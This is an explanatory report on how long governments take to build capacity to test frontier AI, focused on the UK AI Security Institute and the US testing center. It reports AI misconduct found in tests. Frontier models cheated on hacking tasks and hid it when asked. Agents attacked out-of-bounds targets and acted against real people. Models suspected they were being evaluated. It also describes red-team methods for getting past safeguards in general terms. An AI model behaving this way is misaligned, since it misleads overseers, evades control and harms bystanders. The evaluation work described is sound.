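# How long governments take to build the technical capacity to oversee AI

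## What technical capacity consists of and how its growth can be measured

Governments need people and equipment that can examine advanced AI in order to oversee it. Since 2023, several have set up an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. The UK founded the first in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (hereafter "the UK institute"). The US Commerce Department's testing center has had three names (hereafter "the US center"). In the European Union, much of this work is done by the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten countries besides the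 UK that have a body of this kind, including France and Japan.

Technical capacity is a government's own ability to examine AI systems. It consists of staff, computing power ("compute"), access to the models, and skill in evaluation, meaning structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. It is unclear whether this capacity grows steadily as a body gets older or depends mainly on funding and who holds office. The AI institutes are only about three years old, so much of the evidence has to come from older bodies that assess or regulate technology.

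### Why a government cannot rely on company reports

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, test them and publish some of the results. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives reasons for not relying on this testing alone. Company safety research followed no common standard of quality. Most evaluations of frontier models took place inside the companies, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require secret information. To judge whether a model's advice on a chemical weapon would work, a tester has to know what does work, and a government will not share that knowledge with a software company.

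Whittlestone and Clark made this argument before the institutes existed. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), they proposed that governments measure AI systems continuously and do the core of the work in-house, partly because this would give the public sector people who could advise the rest of government. They predicted that without this monitoring, the information gap between governments and companies would widen, and lawmaking would become hurried and ill-informed. They cited as a precedent the US standards agency, NIST, which in 2019 published tests of more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups.

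The testers Whittlestone and Clark proposed would have seen only what an ordinary customer could buy. That is enough for testing a face-recognition product already on sale, but it comes too late for a model that is dangerous on the day of release. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if officials cannot observe development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before they know it exists.

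For simple systems, governments could probably just order companies to disclose more. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a statistical tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its workings are a trade secret, and forced disclosure would largely solve that problem. Governments would learn much less from documents about recent frontier models, which can detect a test and change their behavior during it. Rost's ratings are one analyst's judgments on six cases, but this point does not depend on them.

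The US government has relied more on private auditors. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes this as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies are to hire the auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Auditors may well be able to examine more systems than a small public institute could. But the audited company hires them, and an official who cannot evaluate a model will struggle to tell a good audit from a poor one.

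### The four parts of capacity

Staff means people who can build a test and interpret the results, such as machine-learning engineers, security researchers and biologists. Money is only part of the difficulty in hiring them. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the UK institute, told the magazine GovInsider that slow and restrictive security clearance can keep experts without a long history of UK residence out of classified work. He adds in the magazine's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that name-blind recruitment, though well meant, can make niche technical talent harder to spot. Headcount can overstate a government's capacity to run classified weapons tests, because engineers without clearance cannot contribute to them.

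Compute matters because a serious evaluation runs a model many times, often on long tasks. The UK government promised its institute priority use of a national research computing resource that includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at Bristol. By contrast, *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) found that the EU AI Office had no clear plan for obtaining compute, and it expressed doubt that commercial cloud services would be safe for tests involving sensitive data. The paper also cites work by the UK institute in which larger evaluation budgets revealed higher success rates on hacking tasks, which suggests that a tester short of compute can underestimate a model's abilities.

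Access can rest on a company's consent or on statutory authority, a legal power to demand documents or the model itself. The most valuable kind is pre-deployment access, permission to test a model before its public release. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test that no ordinary customer could have run. Before OpenAI released the model, the institute's testers placed it in simulated hacking exercises and switched off the filters that normally block forbidden activity, to see what it would attempt without them. It attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models had.

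The UK institute's early access to new AI models rested entirely on goodwill, which gave out in September 2026. Early that month, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until US authorities had finished their own review. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports a US official's justification that "they're American companies". The Trump administration then changed its mind, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. During that time, the institute still had its staff, compute and methods and could study released models,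 but it could not count on early access to new American ones, which is central to how it operates.

A law could have helped in part, but a British statute has limited reach over a model that an American firm has yet to release in Britain. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. It also points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither the disclosure of incidents nor any action when public and company assessments differ. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that turning the UK institute, which does the testing, into a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. A separate regulator could meet this objection by demanding access to the model and leaving the testing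 to the institute.

Evaluation skill is the hardest part of technical capacity to see from outside. In July 2026 the UK institute reported that all five frontier models it had tested for cheating on hacking tasks had cheated, and that most did not disclose it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). An unskilled tester would have accepted the models' scores as valid.

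Skill also includes running a test without hurting anyone. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during one of its own hacking evaluations. Staff paused the riskiest hacking tests. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) sets out the repairs: tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a fresh look at how the tests work. Most testing resumed around 1 October. Within about two months, the institute had lost part of its output twice, once because it lacked a safe testing environment and once because it lacked access, with no cut in staff or budget either time. If any of the four parts of capacity is missing, the tests that need it cannot run, however strong the others are.

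### Six milestones

Dated events make it possible to compare bodies that publish very different things about themselves.

| Milestone | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Political decision | A government announces the body, or a legislature passes the act creating it | A strategy that merely recommends one |
| First technical hire | A specialist able to build or run tests starts work | The appointment of a chair or policy staff |
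| First evaluation | The body completes a test of an AI model | A published plan or method |
| First test before release | The body tests a model that the public cannot yet use | A test of a model already on the market |
| First binding power | The day the body may compel documents, access or changes | A company's pledge, or an act not yet in force |
| First use of that power | The body issues a formal demand, order or fine | Informal talks in the shadow of the law |

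Even with these definitions, the choice of start date can change a result by months. British ministers announced the Frontier AI Taskforce, the UK institute's forerunner, in April 2023 and made it a permanent institute that November. Measuring from November understates the time Britain took by seven months. April is the better start date because hiring began under the Taskforce.

Publication also lags behind the work. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, announced its first technical post on evaluations, with results from an exercise the month before. That exercise used publicly available models, so it provides no evidence about tests before release.

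A law can take effect in stages. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its provisions on general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025 (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*).

Some bodies never reach a milestone. The UK institute still has no binding power after three years, so its time to that milestone should be recorded as "more than three years". Leaving such cases out of an average would make governments look faster than they are.

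### Why headcount and budget mislead

Headcount is the easiest figure to find, but it is often a poor measure of technical capacity. The EU AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025. Gardhouse and colleagues note that they were spread over six units, one of them for "AI for Societal Good", and included lawyers, economists and operations staff as well as technologists. METR, a private organization that evaluates AI models, had about 30 people working almost entirely on the risks of AI agents, and may have had more capacity than the AI Office on that subject. Headcount also doesn't account for the size of the task. An institute can double its staff and still fall behind, because public headcount in AI safety does not grow as fast as private research and development, as Wallich told GovInsider.

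Budgets have other faults as a measure of capacity. The initial £100 million for the UK's Taskforce covered more than testing, since its mission included finding new uses for AI in public services. Priority time on a national supercomputer may not appear in an institute's accounts. Announced money can also be conditional. The UK government promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024 to 2025 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed that much.

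In the United States, Congress authorizes and funds government bodies through separate acts. An authorization permits a body to exist, sets out its duties, and may name a sum that Congress intends to spend. The money itself comes from an appropriation, which Congress usually passes each year. Congress can appropriate less than the authorized sum, or nothing, and a body that receives nothing still exists in law but has no staff. A department can also use its general powers and funds to start a unit that no statute mentions, but without an authorization to protect the unit, a later secretary can close it just as easily. A historian who dates American capacity from the authorizing act alone may therefore choose a date when the body had no staff.

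Checklists can also miss a loss of capacity. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* assesses national research capacity by asking, among other things, whether a national institution or program exists, whether the government has set up dedicated funding, and whether it has released a risk report since 2024. A country could lose half of its testers and still meet every criterion it met before. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own scoring, which covers what policies provide on paper and does not estimate whether enforcement works.

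### What the rival views predict

If technical capacity accumulates with time, an oversight body in its tenth year should run more and better tests than one in its third. Capacity should grow steadily, and a tight budget or a new minister should do little damage, because the body keeps its methods, contacts and reputation.

If technical capacity depends on money and politics, an oversight body's age should predict very little about how much it has. Capacity should jump after a new appropriation or a political scare, and fall after elections, budget cuts and changes of leadership.

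On a mixed view, skill accumulates only while funding holds, so it should rise gradually during each funded period and drop when the period ends. When funding returns, a body that quickly regains its old level must have kept its knowledge somewhere, in software, written procedures or a core of long-serving staff. If it has to start again, the knowledge went with the people who left. The mixed view can fit almost any history unless someone says in advance what would refute it. Bodies that stay mediocre through long years of steady funding would refute it, and so would bodies that keep their skill through long years without funding.

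Comparing only bodies that still exist would overstate the effect of age on capacity, because the old ones are those that kept their funding. The sample therefore has to include bodies that have closed. The parts of capacity may also change for different reasons. In 2026, access to American models was lost and restored within three weeks because of one government's decisions. The cause was almost entirely political, but the case provides little evidence about whether skill changes in the same way.

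### An illustration: hiring, quitting and the ceiling

A small model shows why the first few years of any institute are hard to interpret. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Staff next year = staff this year × (1 − quit rate) + new hires

A body that starts from nothing, hires 30 people a year and loses a quarter of its staff each year has 30 people after one year, 52.5 after two (30 × 0.75 + 30) and 69.4 after three. The yearly gain shrinks from 30 to 22.5 to 16.9, even though hiring stays constant, because more people leave as the staff grows. Staff numbers level off at 120, where a quarter of the staff equals the 30 yearly hires. In general, the ceiling is the number of yearly hires divided by the yearly quit rate. The body needs about eight years to reach nine-tenths of its ceiling.

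Now suppose funding for hiring ends once staff have reached 120. Even without dismissals, the number falls to 90 after one year, 67.5 after two and about 51 after three. By then, more than half of a staff that took over a decade to assemble has left.

During its first three years, this body appears to accumulate staff steadily, and a visitor could not see that each year's growth depended on that year's hiring budget. Near the ceiling, each additional year adds almost no staff. The outcome depends heavily on the quit rate. If 10% of staff quit each year instead of 25%, about 87 of the 120 would remain after three years without hiring, and the view that losses are small would be much more plausible.

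The model treats all staff as interchangeable, so it can overstate the body's capacity during a hiring freeze. If people leave at random, the average experience of those who remain rises, and skill falls more slowly than headcount. But if the best testers leave first, because AI companies bid hardest for them, skill falls faster than headcount.

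## The UK AI Security Institute, 2023 to 2026

In under a year, the British government went from having one frontier AI researcher to having a working team of testers. The team then kept growing under three prime ministers from two parties. Because all three supported the institute, it has not had a deep budget cut, and how much capacity would survive one is untested.

### From one researcher to more than a hundred

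In June 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce, later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. The science department that housed it employed about 1,500 civil servants. Hogarth wrote in the taskforce's first progress report (2023) that only one of them was a frontier AI researcher. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused a PhD in April to join and advised the Secretary of State on policy.

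| Date | Technical researchers | Combined experience in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years |
| September 2023 | No figure | Over 50 years |
| October 2023 | No figure | 150 years |
| Early 2024 | 23 | 168 years |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | No figure |
| By 2026 | Over 100 | No figure |

In its first months the Taskforce counted years of experience instead of people. Hogarth (2023), in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, the second progress report, put the total at 150 years and said the research team's capacity had tripled. That measure overstates the capacity of a small senior team, because one researcher with ten years of experience counts as much as five people with two years each, although the five could probably run more tests. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, the third report, put the number of people at 23, or about seven years of experience each. By then growth in experience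 had slowed sharply. The team had added about 100 years between early September and the end of October, before the world's first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, but only 18 between November and January.

Hogarth aimed for 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024, but the published figures do not show whether the institute met that target. The AI Security Institute's fourth report put the team at over 30 in May 2024, so it had grown by about two people a month since February. Reaching 50 by December required adding almost three a month, and reaching 60 required more than four. *Our First Year*, the institute's November 2024 review by Ilott and Leung, gave no headcount.

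The AI Security Institute's "About" page now lists more than 100 technical staff. If the number grew steadily from 30 in May 2024 to 100 in May 2026, it reached 50 at about the end of 2024. The institute therefore probably came close to the bottom of its target range, and it may have done better if it reached 100 well before May 2026.

An outside count from that month looks lower. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Star, gives the institute "roughly 100 employees". The institute's own page lists more than 100 technical staff plus policy, operations and strategy teams, so its total should be noticeably higher. Both pages name Adam Beaumont as interim director, so a gap in time is unlikely to explain the difference. The newspaper most likely either counted only technical staff or rounded down. The safest reading is that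 the institute has slightly over 100 technical staff and a larger total that it has not published.

### How it hired so fast

In April 2023 the government committed an initial £100 million, before it had a team. In June it appointed a chair who reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. In its press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government promised "the same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, which bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Delegated authority lets a chair make decisions that would otherwise have to go up through a department for approval.

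Hogarth had less freedom than that phrase suggests. The Frontier AI Taskforce acknowledged in September that it played "by the same rules as the rest of government". The Treasury controlled its spending like the rest of the department's, the department's top civil servant answered for its accounts, and the usual conflict-of-interest policy covered its appointments. Exemption from the rules therefore explains little of the speed.

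Political backing explains more. Downing Street released Ollie Ilott to direct the Taskforce. He had run the prime minister's domestic private office and had a reputation in Whitehall for recruiting good teams. An ordinary unit in a mid-sized department would have struggled to get an official like him. The Bletchley summit also set a deadline of November 2023, and AI companies had already promised early or priority access to their models, so researchers who joined could expect to have models to test.

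The Taskforce also drew much of its early expertise from outside organizations. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping a post at Oxford. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, came on secondment. ARC Evals, which had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, worked with the Taskforce on the most serious risks, and the security firm Trail of Bits worked on hacking. There were 11 partner organizations by the end of October and more than 20 by February. This approach gave Britain results to show at Bletchley long before it could have trained or hired everyone it needed, but the partners' knowledge remains outside the government.

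Reputation seems to have helped with later hires, though the evidence is a single anecdote from Hogarth, who chaired the Taskforce. He recalled a potential recruit in July 2023 who doubted that the Taskforce would ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving, a well-known safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Irving joined as a research director seven months later. The accumulation view predicts this kind of gain, since each good researcher makes the next one easier to persuade.

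### Pay and departures

Institute staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), including civil-service pay and a supplement for technical skill. That is high for the British government but very low for the field. According to The Star, many staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and a package of $2 million is about ten times the institute's maximum. Hogarth also gave up a stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in early 2023, and by May 2026 it was on course for a valuation of perhaps $900 billion.

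Total funding does not seem to limit the institute's pay. If it paid each of 100 technical staff the full £145,000, their salaries would come to £14.5 million, or 22% of a £66 million annual budget. Doubling those salaries would raise the share to 44%, before pensions and payroll taxes. The pay ceiling probably depends more on how much ministers are willing to pay a civil servant when nurses and soldiers are also asking for raises.

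There is little evidence about departures. David Krueger, a Cambridge professor who helped to set up the research program, returned to academic work and advocacy after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, whom the Taskforce had announced as a research director in October 2023, had agreed by February to collaborate in some other way. Neither appears to have been drawn away by a company offering better pay. The post of director has turned over faster. Ilott was director in November 2024, Beaumont was interim director in May 2026, and Henry de Zoete was director by November 2026.

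The technical leadership has been much more stable. Jade Leung, who joined from OpenAI in October 2023, was still chief technology officer in May 2026. Irving had become chief scientist, Chris Summerfield was still a research director, and Hogarth was still chair. If a core of long-serving people preserves the institute's knowledge, these four are the most likely members.

Some of the staff describe their time there as a government "tour of duty", which implies that they plan to leave. By the staffing model's ceiling formula, if a typical tour lasts two years, half the staff leave each year and the institute has to hire 50 people annually to stay at 100. If a tour lasts four years, it has to hire only 25. The length of a typical tour matters more for the institute's future than its headcount does, but nobody outside the institute can tell whether it is closer to two years or four.

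### Reconciling the budget figures

The institute's own page gives its budget as £66 million per financial year, while The Star reports £360 million of government backing without saying what period it covers. The larger figure is about five and a half times the annual budget, so it cannot be a yearly amount. The newspaper may have added past and promised money together, since the initial £100 million plus four years at £66 million comes to £364 million, but neither source gives a breakdown.

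HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, announced "an additional £120 million investment" in the institute but did not specify over how many years. The £120 million is almost certainly a total, because the same announcement lists a separate item, on AI and jobs, as £10 million per year. Spread over three years, the money would raise the institute's annual budget from £66 million to £106 million, or by about 60%. Over five years, it would add £24 million a year, or 36%.

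A month later, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reported another £500 million in the Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. Those sums also pay for cyber defenses and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The £500 million presumably includes the institute's £120 million, so adding the two would count the £120 million twice.

An institute can spend money only as fast as it can hire people and obtain computing power. The research team grew by about three people a month between 2024 and 2026. A 60% larger budget will not raise that rate unless ministers also raise the pay ceiling. More of the new money may go to grants, contractors and compute. The institute already has over £15 million for grants to outside researchers.

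### Compute

At first, the Taskforce worked with the data science team in Downing Street to get its researchers the computing power they needed for fine-tuning (training an existing model further) and interpretability (studying a model's inner workings). It also helped the science department and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, part of the national AI Research Resource.

The institute now advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute, across the Research Resource and the exascale program. An exascale computer performs at least a billion billion calculations per second. The £1.5 billion is the value of the whole national investment, which universities share, so it does not show how many hours of computing time the institute receives. Priority access is most useful when a machine is fully booked.

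The exascale project also shows how quickly politics can change planned computing capacity. The Conservative government had planned the machine for Edinburgh. Labour ministers canceled it in the summer of 2024, within weeks of taking office, because they considered it unfunded, and they restored it in 2025. Counting the national program as the institute's compute would therefore show a large fall in 2024 and a recovery a year later. The cancellation probably had little effect on testing, because the machine had not been built yet, Isambard-AI went ahead, and much of the computing for a test of a company's private model usually happens on the company's own servers. The institute evaluated 16 models in its first year, a period that included the cancellation.

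### Testing, from Inspect to Mythos

By early February 2024, about ten months after ministers announced the Taskforce, the institute had begun testing models before their release. The government confirmed in that spring's Budget that it had tested a frontier model in this way. By November 2024 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all worked with the institute on tests of their most advanced models, and it had run several joint exercises with the US center.

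Ilott and Leung describe testing methods that vary widely in cost. An automated benchmark asks a model hundreds of questions and quickly gauges what it knows. In red-teaming, specialists spend longer with the model and work through realistic attack scenarios. The most expensive method is the human uplift study, which resembles a medical trial. Novices or students attempt a task that could contribute to harm, some of them with AI help, and the testers measure how much difference the help makes. Uplift studies come closest to measuring what governments care about, because a model can know a great deal about pathogens without making a beginner any more dangerous.

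Inspect, the institute's software for running evaluations, preserves some of its testers' skill when they leave. A tester uses it to set a model a task, give the model tools, record what it does and score the result. The institute released the code publicly in May 2024 and added dozens of ready-made evaluations that November. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including some in the United States, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. Other people could keep using and repairing Inspect if Britain closed the institute. But the tests go out of date quickly. A tester may learn nothing about this year's models from a hacking exercise that last year's models failed, so Inspect stays useful only if people keep writing harder tasks.

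The institute's red team had become quick at getting past models' safeguards by 2026. In May of that year, it took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team works partly by hand and partly with an algorithm that sends thousands of variations of a forbidden request until one works. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it gives the details to the companies so they can fix them.

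The institute's best-known test came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model named Mythos but withheld it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government organization outside the United States to receive access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. Around the same time, the institute reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had become much faster at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would usually take a skilled human about 20 hours.

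The institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. The testing may have taken longer, because testers with early access can start work before an announcement. Even so, the institute needed about a month to publish results from its April 2024 exercise, which covered models already on the market. Publishing useful findings on a secret model within a week shows that it became more capable over those two years. That skill may not be enough to secure access, however. Anthropic let the institute examine Mythos in April 2026 but declined to submit its latest model in September, although the institute's testers had not become less skilled.

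### What the institute cannot see or compel

Any company can refuse the institute's requests without breaking a law. The institute cannot demand access to a model, order a repair or delay a release. Ilott and Leung wrote that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe. It also withholds some results from the public, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon would be dangerous. This makes it difficult for outsiders to judge the quality of its work.

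Sources differ on how much the institute knows about how companies build their models. The institute advertises "privileged access to their development approaches", but The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how top models are trained and created. Both can be true if a company explains its safety process and security measures in confidence but withholds its training data and methods. The newspaper's more specific account deserves more weight on training, because the institute's phrase could cover almost any amount of sharing and comes from a page that is partly a recruiting pitch.

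Testers who see only the finished model can measure what it does during the test, but they cannot check whether the company trained it on very similar exercises, which would inflate its score, or whether training rewarded it for hiding mistakes.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Parliament to fill many of these gaps. Besides model access, the ten gaps it lists include no controls on how companies use models internally before release, no power to halt deployment, and weak protection for whistleblowers. The committee said the institute's work depends on voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and urged the government to protect both. It also said that decisions about acceptable risk belong to ministers who answer to Parliament.

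### The law that has not arrived

Britain has been promising a frontier AI law since before the institute had 100 technical staff. The Conservative government that founded the institute chose not to legislate, arguing that premature or overly broad rules could damage innovation. Labour, which took office in July 2024, agreed with a Commons committee that AI needed specific legislation and promised to consult "shortly" on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to the Society for Computers and Law's article *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

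The government also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing through an act of Parliament. Ilott and Leung welcomed this in November 2024 as a step toward "the power and independence" the institute needed. The government described the aim more modestly, as strengthening the institute's voluntary work with developers. The act would have made the institute harder to close, but any right to demand a model would have had to come from the separate rules on companies.

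By the summer of 2026 neither had arrived. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. As eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports, he also pointed out that developers including Google DeepMind already gave the institute recent frontier models before release. That was a reasonable argument for patience in July, but it was much weaker by the end of September, after Anthropic's refusal and the White House's request that American companies hold their models back.

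The interruption did not change the institute's public position. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, the institute said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers and wanted to help them agree on best practice that might later become formal standards. The institute depends on companies' goodwill, which gives it an obvious reason to take this position. The Commons committee's report of 18 November found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Twelve days later, the prime minister's announcement on AI safety mentioned only one bill, on cyber security and resilience. That bill covers essential services, data centers and managed IT providers, and would require firms to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it does not give the institute access to models.

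After more than two years of promises, Britain still has no frontier AI bill, and the government has shifted its effort toward international standards. Legislation has been the slow part of building British capacity, although it needs no scarce engineers and very little money. To pass a bill, ministers would have to accept a dispute with companies, and possibly with Washington, over a law whose reach over American models is uncertain.

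### Three prime ministers

Rishi Sunak, who created the institute, lost office in July 2024. Labour kept it, although new governing parties often close their predecessors' favorite projects and Labour had just canceled the exascale machine. Keir Starmer's government also drew the institute closer to Downing Street. Leung served as the prime minister's AI adviser while remaining the institute's chief technology officer, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

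The institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, but its research program changed less than the new name suggests. In February 2024 it was testing AI systems for misuse in hacking and in chemistry and biology, for effects on society, for dangerous autonomy and for weak safeguards. Its current list of research areas still covers hacking, safeguards, autonomy, human influence and the resilience of society. The list also includes a safety subject, alignment, which is the study of whether AI systems reliably behave as intended. Staff could keep using the tests they had built under the old name.

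Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and the departments around the institute changed again. The government published the AI minister's October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), under the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The institute's website still named the old science department at the end of November. The Treasury announced the extra £120 million three months after Burnham took office.

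This is a good record for a body that no statute protects, but all three prime ministers wanted the institute, and public concern about AI rose throughout the period. The institute has not yet faced a government that regards it as a waste of money or an obstacle to industry. Its lack of powers may have helped it survive, because companies have little reason to lobby for the closure of a body that cannot fine or block them. If so, giving it those powers would fix one weakness but give companies more reason to lobby against it.

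The Tony Blair Institute proposed making the AI Security Institute an independent arm's-length body, which would protect it from a reorganization or a hostile minister but put some distance between it and Downing Street. Direct access to the prime minister brought the AI Security Institute its first director and much of its early speed. An independent body might have taken far longer to find a director and begin its work.

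Pressure came instead from the White House, which asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to hold their models from British testers. It wanted to be sure that US systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). British support for the institute was as strong as it had ever been, but it made no difference for 17 days.

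### The letter of 29 November 2026

At the end of November the institute's director and research director wrote to warn the prime minister about the pace of AI development. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. Companies were already using AI to build their next models, and clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only "once it is already under way" (quoted in Self, 2026, *Burnham*). Burnham asked them to publish the four-page letter the next day.

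Some of the evidence came from the institute's own tests, which had found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then were improving faster still, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). Doubling every eight months multiplies task length by about 2.8 in a year, and doubling every five months by about 5.3. The institute's technical staff grew about 1.8-fold a year between May 2024 and May 2026. Task length and headcount are different things, and better software lets each tester do more. But a team has to keep designing longer and harder tests to distinguish between models, and people who can design them are scarce.

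*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that De Zoete and Burnikell also acknowledged in the letter that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Faisal also reports that in 85% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected that it was being tested. If a model behaves better when tested, a test that finds no problems is weaker evidence than it was in 2024, even if the tester is more skilled.

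The letter is weaker evidence of the institute's political strength than it may seem. It shows that the institute can get the prime minister's attention and speak bluntly in public. But it also supported a policy that Burnham was about to announce, an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. A finding that embarrassed the prime minister would be a much better test of the institute's independence.

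Burnham responded to the warning by creating a cabinet committee on AI and giving the institute more work. He offered its expertise to other countries and to companies that want independent evaluations. The institute also has to publish details of new international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 December, two weeks after the announcement. Earlier in November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri had written that the institute must avoid overstretching its technical staff. Those staff will now have to write standards and advise foreign governments while testing each new model.

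## The US center for testing AI models, 2023 to 2026

The United States announced its testing center in the same week of November 2023 that Britain made its Taskforce a permanent institute. Congress has since given the center $10 million in each of three fiscal years, under two presidents. Over the same period, the center's name, leaders and freedom to publish have changed repeatedly. The flat budget explains why the center stayed small, but not most of these changes.

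### The first year

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute while in London for the Bletchley summit. The Commerce Department placed it inside NIST, the standards agency, which does measurement work and writes voluntary guidance but does not regulate AI companies.

Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser at the White House, became the center's director in February 2024. In March, Congress gave the center its first dedicated money, up to $10 million. Paul Christiano joined as head of AI safety in April. He had led alignment research at OpenAI and then founded the organization behind ARC Evals, which had helped the British Taskforce in its first months. The US and British governments drew their early expertise from the same small group of people.

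In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The institute and its UK counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October, and OpenAI's o1 before its release in December. They tested both models on biology, hacking and software development, and also tested Claude's safeguards. American testers got around those safeguards in most cases using publicly known methods. OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%.

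The center ran its first pre-release test of a model in under a year, only slightly slower than Britain and with a fraction of Britain's funding. Working jointly with the British testers probably helped, since they had already been through the process several times.

### The hiring drive and the dismissals

Biden's order also directed agencies to recruit AI specialists quickly, an effort the White House called the AI talent surge. Agencies could skip parts of the usual hiring process for these posts, and some recruits came on fixed-term fellowships. The White House counted more than 150 hires by April 2024 and more than 200 by July. The July total is about twice the UK institute's current technical staff, but the hires were spread across many departments, and most did not test frontier models.

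In February 2025 the new Trump administration told agencies to dismiss probationary employees, most of whom are in their first year or two in a post and have little protection. Agencies dismissed roughly 25,000 people across all occupations before courts intervened. There appears to be no separate total for AI specialists, but dismissing probationary employees affected new teams most. The US Digital Service, which places technologists in agencies, lost about 40 people this way in mid-February, and 21 of the remaining 65 or so resigned later that month. It lost well over half its staff in two weeks. At a quit rate of 25% a year, losing that many would have taken about three years. On 1 March the government closed 18F, another in-house technology team, which had about 90 staff.

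The AI Safety Institute was vulnerable because it was barely a year old and nearly everyone in it was new. Kelly left in early February. Press reports that month said NIST might dismiss up to 500 people, but it is unclear how many the institute lost. Its standing also fell. The administration left it out of that month's AI summit in Paris, according to Axios' *Scoop: AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

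### A new name for similar work

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. FedScoop judged that its main role was "more or less the same" as before. In slides for staff and advisers, NIST described the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI systems (NIST, 2025). According to SSTI's summary, the Commerce Department's list of tasks for the center included voluntary agreements with AI developers and guidelines for measuring the security of AI systems.

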